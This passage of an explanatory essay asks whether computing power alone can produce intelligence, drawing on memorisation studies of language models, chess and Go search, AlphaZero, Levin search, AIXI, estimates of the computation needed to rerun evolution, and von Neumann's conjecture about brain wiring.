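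To classify a new picture, the program treats it as a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour in each pixel. It compares two pictures by subtracting their numbers, squaring the differences and adding them up, so a small total means a close match. Doing this for 79 million pictures would be slow, so the program first picks 16,000 candidates using a summary of 19 numbers per picture, and makes the full comparison only for those. It then uses the labels of the closest matches to label the new picture.

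Only about 44% of the labels were right, because search engines often return pictures unrelated to the search word. The researchers reduced the effect of these errors with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. If one close match is labeled "sparrow" and another "finch", both can count as votes for "bird". The system detected people, who appear in many of the pictures, about as well as detectors designed only for that purpose.

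That result supports Moravec, since a general procedure with a big disk had matched specialised engineering. However, the specialised detectors were weak compared with people. Four volunteers looking for cars in tiny pictures clearly outperformed the best vision programs of the day, which were given full-size ones. The tiny pictures therefore held much more information than any program was extracting.

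The system also relied on some human insight. Lexicographers had built the WordNet hierarchy by hand, and any measure of similarity makes assumptions about vision. A measure that only compares pixels is a poor one, because moving a picture slightly to the left can change most of the pixel values without changing what it shows. Torralba and colleagues also defined measures that allow for shifts and changes of scale, which added knowledge about pictures that the 79 million examples had not supplied.

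### When nothing in store comes close

There are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, while a person sees perhaps 10¹¹ frames in a hundred years. Real scenes surely fill only a tiny, regular part of that space, as Torralba and colleagues hoped. Even that part is difficult to cover with stored examples, because scenes can vary in many ways at once.

Suppose scenes of some kind vary in d independent ways, such as the angle of the light or the position of a chair. With N stored pictures spread evenly across these variations, the typical distance from a new picture to its nearest match shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many pictures, which is four times as many if d is 2 and about a million times as many if d is 20. At the price trend Moravec found, storage for a million times as many pictures would require a thirty-year wait, and someone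 would still have to collect the pictures.

Text has the same problem. If about 32 words could plausibly come next at each point, as Shannon's estimate implies, there are roughly 10¹⁵ plausible ten-word sequences. A trillion words of text can contain at most a trillion of these, or about one in a thousand. For twenty-word sequences, the share is less than one in 10¹⁷. Halevy and colleagues were right about short phrases, which recur often, but most whole sentences do not recur.

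*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) took the n-gram approach about as far as it has gone, indexing 5 trillion tokens and setting no limit on n. Given some text, the program finds the longest run of words at the end of the text that also appears in the collection, and predicts whatever followed it there. This needed an algorithmic insight to be usable, because a count of every sequence would be far too big to store. The program instead uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can find a phrase by repeated halving in a little over forty steps.

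The program predicted the next token of human writing correctly 47% of the time. That is impressive for a program that only copies, and adding its predictions to those of neural models improved their predictions too. But the program was given human text to continue at every step of the test. When a program has to continue from its own words, its text soon differs from any passage a person wrote, and the longest match shrinks to a few words, which may come from a text on an unrelated subject.

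### Whether large language models are tables

A large language model is a neural network trained, like an n-gram model, to predict the next token, but on trillions of tokens. Critics have therefore suggested that it is really a lookup table, and that its apparent reasoning is retrieval of something it has stored.

One way to test this is to measure how much a network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style networks on random strings, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. As they added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Networks trained on real text memorised up to a similar limit. Given more text, they retained less about individual passages and became better at predicting new ones.

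At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If its training text is 15 trillion tokens long, then at four letters per token and Shannon's one bit per letter, the text contains about 60 trillion bits. That is some two thousand times what the model can store, so the model cannot be a table of all its training text. It could still have memorised one part in two thousand, a lot of text that might well include famous passages and popular test questions. The networks that Morris and colleagues measured had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to much larger models is an extrapolation.

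Capacity alone does not settle the question, because a network might store a blurred summary of its examples and match new cases against that. Researchers have to examine what a network does internally to find out, and so far they have done this most completely for small networks doing simple tasks.

Addition is a good choice because Yudkowsky's parable made fun of researchers who hope a machine will learn to add by reading millions of sums. Quirke and Barez (2023) did almost exactly that in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer (the network design behind today's language models) on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, written as text. Although it trained on fewer than one in five thousand of the sums, the network answered new ones with few errors, which a table of the training examples could not have done.

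Quirke and Barez traced how it worked. A transformer contains attention heads, components that bring together information from different positions in the text. For a typical digit of the answer, the network used three of them:

1. One head adds the two digits in that column and ignores any carry, which gives ten possible results.
2. Another looks one column to the right and finds whether those digits produce a carry, add up to exactly nine, or do neither.
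3. The remaining head looks two columns to the right and finds whether those digits produce a carry.

Together these give 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think that a later part of the network has memorised the correct digit for each combination, although they had not proved this by experiment. They did test the heads, by replacing each one's output with its average value. This raised the network's error on simple sums from 0.05 to 3.7 for the head that adds the column, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

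If this account is right, the network does contain a lookup table, but one with 60 entries per digit instead of 10 billion for the whole task. The rest is a procedure, and it is slightly wrong. For each digit, the network takes account of only two columns to the right, so it handles 45 + 55 but is unreliable on 445 + 555, where a carry has to travel through several columns. Tests on random sums might miss this error because long carries are rare.

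Quirke and Barez describe a stranger procedure that Nanda and colleagues (2023) had found earlier in a network that does modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a ten-hour clock 5 + 7 gives 2. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add by rotating around a circle, using trigonometric identities that nobody had given it.

These experiments refute the claim that a network trained only to predict the next symbol must become a lookup table. They also undermine the parable, at least for addition. But both networks were tiny and each learned a single task with an exact rule, so they are weak evidence about what a frontier model does when someone asks it for legal advice.

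Tests of larger models have found plenty of memorising. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics by the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave it the first 60% of the wording of problems from MATH-500, a popular test, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It could not do this for any problem in a set that appeared after its release. Its high scores on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence that it can reason.

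For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to difficult competition problems so that the usual method no longer solved them. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the changed problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 lower. The models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. Scores changed much less when the usual method still applied.

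Defenders of the models can reply that the rewritten problems were harder as well as unfamiliar, so part of the drop would have happened anyway, and that students also misread altered versions of questions they know. More importantly, a table of memorised answers would have failed nearly all the altered problems, and the models still solved most of them. The results suggest that these models had stored solution methods as well as answers, but did not always apply the right one. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and the exact drops may not carry over to newer ones.

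Testing a model on altered problems can show that it is doing more than retrieving a stored answer, but researchers would have to trace the computation inside the network to learn what else it is doing. Quirke and Barez did this for a network with one layer and a vocabulary of twelve symbols, but even there they could not work out how it calculated the first digits of the answer.

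## Searching through all the possibilities

A search program generates candidate answers, tests each one and keeps the best, so it can handle cases unlike any stored example. It needs a way to test candidates, called a verifier, and enough time to get through them. Chess was a natural place to start because its rules come close to providing a verifier.

### Looking ahead in chess

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began with the perfect player, a machine that follows every line of play to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but a large understatement.)

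The program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is winning. Shannon's rough formula gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The difference between the two totals is the score of the position.

To choose a move, the program works backwards from these scores. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black will always pick the reply with the lowest score. White's three moves are therefore worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1.

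Shannon used the term "type A" for a chess program that examines every move to a fixed depth. With b moves available at each turn and a depth of d turns, the program has to score b^d positions. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond each. The program would also play badly, because it would stop searching after three moves even if that was halfway through an exchange of queens.

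Shannon preferred what he called a type B chess program, which follows checks, captures and threats until the position settles down and ignores most other moves. People seem to play this way. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one case the master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon thought computers should rely more on calculation than people do, but that "a little selection goes a long way".

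### Cutting branches without losing anything

Programmers later found a method, called alpha-beta pruning, that skips most of the tree and still always gets the same answer as a full search. Shannon's nine positions are enough to show how it works. Suppose the program has scored all three replies to White's first option and found that it guarantees +1. The first reply it scores for the second option is worth −7. It can ignore the other two replies, because Black already has an answer that makes this option worse than the first. If the first reply it scores for the third option is also worth less than +1, the program scores five positions instead of nine.

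Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the method in 1975. In the best case, when the program always happens to look at the strongest move first, it scores 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions for an even depth d, instead of b^d. If the moves come in random order, the figure is roughly b^(3d/4). The usual value of b for chess is 35. At a depth of eight turns, or four moves by each side, the costs are as follows, with times for a machine that scores 200 million positions per second:

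| Method | Positions scored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | 2.3 × 10¹² | about 3 hours |
| Alpha-beta, random order | about 1.8 × 10⁹ | about 9 seconds |
| Alpha-beta, best order | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 0.015 seconds |

In the best case, this insight is equivalent to a 750,000-fold increase in speed, close to the million-fold increase Moravec wanted. But a program can look at the strongest moves first only if it already has some idea which they are. Chess programs make quick guesses, for instance by trying captures early or by using the results of a shallower search to order the moves for a deeper one.

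Pruning slows the growth of the search but doesn't stop it. Looking ahead one more move by each side multiplies the work by 1,225 in a full search and by 35 with perfect pruning. At the price trend Moravec found in 1976, hardware would take about fifteen years to improve enough to handle that extra work in a full search, and just under eight years with perfect pruning.

Type B programs, which search only selected moves, were more popular until the 1970s, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*. By then, faster machines and more efficient search methods had made type A programs, which search every move, stronger. Selective search will sometimes skip the winning move, a weakness that full search doesn't have. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some selection added.

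### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Deep Blue considered 200 million positions per second and Kasparov two. At those rates, Deep Blue would consider 36 billion positions in three minutes and Kasparov 360.

A hundred-million-fold advantage adds only about five turns of search depth without pruning, or about ten with perfect pruning, because the tree grows so quickly with each turn. Kasparov's knowledge of chess nearly made up for those extra turns, which gives some idea of how much computation it took to replace that knowledge.

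Deep Blue had plenty of chess knowledge. Its designers cared less about the speed of their special-purpose chips than about including every rule for judging positions in the chess books, along with extra rules for the known weaknesses of computer players. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, reported in 2002 that the chip recognised about 8,000 patterns. The machine also had stored openings and tables of solved endings. Schaeffer credits successes like this one to a better understanding of the games, major algorithmic insights and much better hardware. Deep Blue would have struggled to beat Kasparov if it had lacked any of the three.

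### Why the same approach failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The number of possible moves, about 250 in a typical position, is only part of the reason chess methods failed at Go, though people often cite it as the explanation. A machine with Deep Blue's speed would need about 2,400 years for a full search to eight turns, but about 40 seconds with perfect pruning.

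The larger difficulty is scoring the positions reached after those eight turns. A chess program can do this fairly well by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the game as so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. Without a usable score, a program can't tell good positions from bad ones, however many it reaches. It also can't order its moves well, so it loses much of the benefit of pruning.

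From 2006, Go programmers partly got around the need for a formula to judge unfinished games. They had the program play many random games from a position to the end and count how many each side won, since the rules settle who has won a finished game. Computation replaced knowledge that nobody could put into words, although someone had to invent the technique first. The random games raised programs to the level of strong amateurs, but they still needed a large head start to beat professionals.

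### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks that learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaZero, which started with the rules and no human games. It learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) separately, using the same method.

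AlphaZero has a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. These outputs guide a search that repeatedly plays out lines from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. The program then chooses among the moves it has explored most.

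Training works by making the network predict what the search will find:

1. The program plays a game against itself and searches before every move. It records π, the share of the search that went to each possible move.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the result z.
3. The program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large parameters. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the choices the search made.
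4. The improved network guides the search in later games, so the search gives it better examples to learn from.

After four hours of chess training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute per move, but in 2018 DeepMind published the results of a much longer match under fairer conditions, which AlphaZero also won.

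Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like", and connect it with Shannon's proposal. But the number of positions searched is a misleading measure of brute force, because AlphaZero runs a large neural network on each one. A rough count from the network's design gives about three billion operations per chess position, or more than 10¹⁴ per second. That is far more arithmetic than Stockfish could have done on its 64 processor threads. AlphaZero spent most of this computation on judging positions well instead of reaching more of them. Before the match, DeepMind had also used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the practice games.

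The best evidence of how much search contributed comes from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go. Its developers measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one. The complete program scored 5,185. When the network played the move it rated most likely, without searching, it scored 3,055, close to the rating of the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. The network could therefore play at about a professional level without looking ahead, but needed search to play better than that. It had, however, learned much of this ability by imitating the results of millions of earlier searches.

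AlphaZero is good evidence for part of Moravec's case. A general method with a lot of computing power did better than decades of hand-tuned chess knowledge. It doesn't show that hardware alone is enough, because using search to train the network that guides the search was a new idea, and a 1990s chess program on the same chips would only have run its old method faster. AlphaZero's method also depended on the rules of the game, which let DeepMind generate as many correctly scored practice games as it could pay for, and conversation has no such rules.

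### The Lighthill report

Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, made a strong early attack on search as a route to AI. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of the field, and published his survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He thought AI had been disappointing for twenty-five years, and that one general reason was that researchers had not recognised the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

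His clearest example was the automatic proof of theorems. Logicians had procedures that would eventually find a proof if one existed, and researchers had hoped that computers could make them practical. But according to Lighthill, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Only programs that contained a lot of human knowledge about a particular problem did well. He said the same about chess programs, which played like good club players. Their intelligence came from the people who had written their scoring formulas, while the computer added speed and reliability.

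This objection to Moravec's argument predates his essay, and the arithmetic supports the objection. If a search has b choices at each step, a million times more computing power lets it look log(10⁶)/log(b) steps further, which is about twenty steps when b is 2 but only about four when b is 35.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy replied to Lighthill that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" in AI usually meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill was disappointed that programs needed so much human knowledge, but McCarthy thought that how to represent knowledge in a computer was the central research problem, and that Lighthill had missed it. McCarthy also corrected him on chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually made mistakes because they had not examined the right line of play, rather than because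 they had misjudged the final position. In the same volume as Lighthill's report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that basic AI research had its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and did not have to be justified by its contributions to automation or brain science.

Both men were too pessimistic about speed, at least in chess. McCarthy had lost a £250 bet that computers would play much better by 1978, and he expected master-level play to wait until programmers could easily put general patterns into their programs. But machines reached master level in the early 1980s, mainly by searching deeper. Lighthill had reported that learning programs were "not considered applicable" to chess, which AlphaZero later contradicted. Lighthill was more accurate in doubting that general-purpose systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge would arrive in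 the twentieth century.

Lighthill's mathematics is correct for unguided search. Every success in chess and Go came from shrinking the search tree or judging positions better, then using fast hardware to search what was left. Lighthill was wrong to assume that human experts would always have to supply the guidance, since AlphaZero learned its own.

### Searching for the program itself

A much more ambitious idea is to search for the intelligent program itself. Any computer program is a string of bits, so given a test for intelligence, a machine could in principle generate every string, run each one and keep the first that passes. Nobody would need to understand how that program worked.

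Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them in advance, so a machine that ran programs one after another would eventually get stuck. Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, published a solution in 1973, now called universal search. The machine works in phases. In phase k, it runs each program of l bits for 2^(k−l) steps and checks any answers, so each program gets twice as much time as in the previous phase. Shorter programs get more time, but every program that stops eventually gets enough time to finish. No program in Levin's scheme is the beginning of another, which ensures that phase k takes at most 2^k steps.

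Suppose that some program of l bits solves the problem, and that running it and checking its answer takes t steps. It succeeds in the first phase that gives it t steps, by which time the machine has done at most about

4 × 2^l × t

steps in total. The factor 2^l depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem. In the technical sense that complexity theorists use, Levin's search is therefore as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor.

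The constant factor makes the search impractical. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters, a few lines of code at most, but its constant factor, 2¹⁰⁰⁰, is about 10³⁰¹. Suppose one of the largest AI clusters of 2026 performs roughly 10²¹ operations per second. Even if the program needed only one step to solve the problem, the search could take more than 10²⁷² years. In one year the same cluster could try programs of up to about 95 bits, or twelve characters. Each extra bit doubles the work, so at the price trend Moravec found, the search would advance by one bit every eighteen months and reach 1,000 bits after more than 1,300 years.

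Under the same formula, if a programmer can work out twenty bits of the program in advance, the search takes about a million times less computation. Twenty bits is less than three characters of code, so a modest hint about what the program should look like can help as much as Moravec's entire million-fold increase in computing power.

### An agent that considers every possible world

Levin's search solves problems that come with a verifier. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent called AIXI, which needs only a reward signal. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over time.

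AIXI doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations. It discards those that disagree with what it has seen so far, and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−l(q)), where l(q) is the program's length in bits. This makes simple explanations count for more. It then considers every possible plan π, meaning a complete set of instructions for how to respond to whatever happens, and gives it the value

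V(π) = Σ 2^(−l(q)) R(q, π),

where the sum covers all the remaining programs and R is the total reward that the plan would earn if q were the real world. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs, including some that never stop. Hutter described a time-bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl uses only programs for which it can find a proof that the estimate is not too high. It then follows the program with the highest estimate. Each decision takes about 2^l × t steps, after an even longer search for the proofs. If l is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰¹ × t steps per decision.

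These results support a version of the hardware-alone thesis. With unlimited computation, a short, fully specified procedure would do at least as well as any agent program within the limits, as long as a proof of that program's honesty exists. Its designers would not need to know anything about vision, language or reasoning, only the ideas of trying every program and preferring short explanations, which take about a page to describe.

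AIXI and Levin's search do not show that people could ever build enough hardware. Kalai's worry that an efficient program might take exponentially long to find applies exactly to Levin's search. The theory also still needs a good test, since someone has to supply a reward that goes up when the machine does what people want. The preference for short programs depends on the language they are written in, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave very badly. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI that learned to play simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a small version of Pac-Man. However, it considered only a narrow family of possible worlds, chosen because computers can handle that family efficiently.

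### Running evolution again

Natural selection is the one known search that produced intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Organisms varied, and the variations that left more descendants were preserved. If a computer could run a similar search, people would not need to understand minds to build one.

Evolution did not try every possible genome, and in his 1976 essay Moravec explained why it did not have to. Finding the best assembly of parts usually takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a search instead builds small assemblies first and then combines them into larger ones, the number of trials grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and linearly with the number of stages, apart from a little extra work for overall planning. He listed nature's stages as atoms, amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals.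 A design found this way is probably less efficient than the best possible one.

A combination lock shows how much searching in stages can shorten a search. Ten dials with ten positions each have ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can set them one at a time and needs at most a hundred tries. Without the clicks, working in stages would not help. Staged search therefore requires partial solutions that are better than nothing, and whether intelligence has enough of them is an empirical question. Animals with simple nervous systems survive and reproduce, which suggests that intelligence has at least some.

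Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution. They counted only creatures with nervous systems, because engineers can power machines with electricity and don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), together they have 10²⁴ neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom raised to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. They estimated that simulating all these neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron has to be.

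The lower figure seems to be a mistake. Simulating a billion years of activity in 10²⁵ neurons within one year is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons in real time. The least demanding neuron model they describe needs about one FLOP/s per neuron, so the total should be about 10³⁴ FLOP/s. The correction doesn't change their conclusion that a direct simulation is far out of reach. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the cluster assumed above would need ten billion years by their published lower figure and ten trillion by the corrected one.

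In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total, as part of a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. This is close to Shulman and Bostrom's corrected lower figure, which comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP if sustained for a year. The cluster would need about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra treated her estimate as near an upper limit and gave it only a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

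An engineer would surely waste less than evolution did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of it involved things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they admit they don't know whether it would save 5, 10 or 25. To do Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP in a year, the cluster would need savings of 12 to 13 orders of magnitude, which is near the middle of that range.

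The search could also take more computation than estimated, because a computer would have to simulate a physically realistic world, which evolution already had. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That may be right, but designing it would require knowing which challenges lead to intelligence. Much of the reduction in computation would therefore come from insight, so a plan that needed less computation would also rely less on brute force.

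### Whether Earth was lucky

All these estimates assume that a second run of evolution would succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people cannot tell from their own existence how likely that is. Intelligence might evolve easily and appear on most planets that have life, or it might require so much luck that it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, every civilisation that looks back at its own history must find that evolution succeeded. This is called an observation selection effect.

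If intelligence took that much luck, 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for only one attempt at rerunning evolution, which would almost certainly produce animals but none with human-like intelligence. The objection also weakens Moravec's argument that the existence of intelligent animals should give engineers great confidence.

How much this objection weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the objection mostly disappears. Some people find this suspicious because the conclusion hardly depends on any facts about life on Earth. Under a rival view, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist.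 If the universe is big enough for intelligence to evolve on at least a few planets even when it is unlikely, observers will find that it evolved on their own planet whether evolving it is easy or hard. Only the details of the evolutionary record can then help to decide between the two possibilities.

Selection guarantees that the observers' own lineage became intelligent, but it guarantees nothing about their distant relatives. Moravec's examples of octopuses and birds are useful because their intelligence evolved independently of ours. An octopus can pull the cork from a container to reach a lobster, which is hard to explain by luck that only our own ancestors needed. The step from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is therefore probably not one of the extremely unlikely ones.

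Human intelligence could still have depended on luck at either of two points. The simple ancestor that octopuses and people share might have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, or the step from ape to human might be the rare one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on views other than self-indication, the evidence is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular ways it could be hard. Where the luck occurred would matter a great deal to an engineer. Programmers could copy a fortunate ancestral design from living animals and begin the search there, but a rare step between ape and human would come at the end of the search, when each candidate has a large brain and takes the most computation to test.

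## Copying the brain without understanding it

Engineers don't need to rerun evolution if they can copy a brain it has already produced. With a good enough microscope, they might copy the brain's wiring into a computer without knowing how the brain thinks. There is also an old argument that, for some abilities, nobody will ever find a shorter explanation than the wiring itself.

### Von Neumann's conjecture

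The mathematician John von Neumann made that argument in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948 and published in 1951. He started from a 1943 result by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. Their simplified neuron has excitatory and inhibitory inputs and a threshold of one or two. It sends out a pulse, after a fixed delay, if the number of excitatory pulses arriving together reaches the threshold and no inhibitory pulse arrives. A neuron with threshold two can therefore compute "A and B", one with threshold one can compute "A or B", and an inhibitory input provides "not". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these neurons can carry out any behaviour that somebody can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

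Von Neumann argued that some network could perform any function of the mind that could be described exactly. He thought this ended an old dispute, in which critics had named functions that they said no mechanism could perform.

That left open whether anyone could say exactly what the function was. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. The description gets longer as it is extended to triangles with curved sides, gaps in their outlines, or nothing but shading, and its boundaries remain vague. Triangles are also a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, the general ability to see that two things are alike. He saw no basis for saying whether a definition of it would fill thousands of volumes or millions, and he suggested that the "connection pattern of the visual brain itself" might be the simplest definition.

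In the discussion afterwards, he added that a network designed from a description of the brain's outward behaviour would probably be much larger than the brain, and perhaps too large to fit in the universe. The crudest such network would be a version of Block's lookup table built from neurons, with a separate group of neurons to detect each combination of inputs that calls for a response.

If von Neumann was right about vision, nobody will write a vision program by first finding a compact theory of seeing, but people could still copy the brain's wiring. But he did not conclude that hardware was enough. In the same lecture he gave three reasons why artificial machines were so much simpler than brains. Their parts were too big and too unreliable, and there was no proper mathematical theory of complicated machines. The largest computers then had about 20,000 switching elements, while he estimated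 that the human nervous system had about 10¹⁰ neurons. He thought people were unlikely to be able to build much more complex machines without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information". Such a theory would have to count the steps in a calculation, which formal logic ignored, and allow for parts that sometimes fail.

Complexity theorists have since studied how many steps computations take. But von Neumann's doubt was wrong as a forecast about the number of parts. A current AI chip has around 200 billion transistors, ten million times as many switches as the machines he described, and its designers had nothing like the general theory he wanted. He might have answered that a chip is big without being complicated, because it consists largely of the same few circuits repeated. To judge that reply, we need a measure of complication, and he complained that nobody had clearly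 formulated that concept.

### The length of the shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found such a measure. Write an object as a string of bits, x. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer and l(p) is the length of the program p in bits. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. So do the first million binary digits of π, even though they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There aren't enough short programs to go round, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

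Changing the computer U changes the complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines, which hardly matters for long strings. A bigger problem is that no program can calculate K in general. Producing a short description of an object shows that it has one, but proving that no shorter one exists is usually impossible.

In these terms, von Neumann's conjecture is that the shortest program able to see as the visual brain does is about as long as a list of the visual brain's connections. A much shorter program would refute it.

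### The genome and the wiring

Every visual brain grew from a fertilised egg, so the genome could provide a shorter description. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities (2 bits), for a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, use this figure as an upper limit and note that much of the genome is redundant and most of it does not code for protein.

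Listing the wiring of a human brain means recording, for each of its 10¹⁴ synapses, which of some 10¹¹ neurons it leads to. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, or about 37. The table gives the same calculation for two small animals, the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, using neuron and synapse counts from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

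| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Bits to list the wiring | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 5,000 | 4 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Human | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ |

The worm's genome could hold the wiring list of its nervous system thousands of times over. The fly's genome and wiring list are similar in size. The human wiring list is about 600,000 times longer than the human genome, and would still be about 17,000 times longer if each synapse took only one bit.

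The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019). He argued that a large animal's genome has no room to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them, such as a pattern to repeat in many parts of the brain. Those rules must also produce a good deal of ability, because spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours, too soon to have learned how from experience. Von Neumann made a similar point in 1948, saying that a gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues" about the organism it helps to build.

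The comparison seems to refute his conjecture for whatever part of human vision is inborn, since the genome describes how to grow that part in far fewer bits than it takes to describe the wiring. But a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the cell contains information too, although it would have to contain a great deal to make up a factor of 17,000. Growth also involves chance. In *C. elegans*, up to 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. An exact map of one human brain may therefore be nearly incompressible, like a record of coin tosses. But a brain doesn't need those particular accidents to see, because another person's brain has different ones and sees just as well.

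### A recipe for a network

Much of vision is learned, and the genome cannot describe what a person will see. Lillicrap and Kording use artificial networks to examine this. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. The trained network consists of millions of numbers, and although all of them are open to inspection, nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

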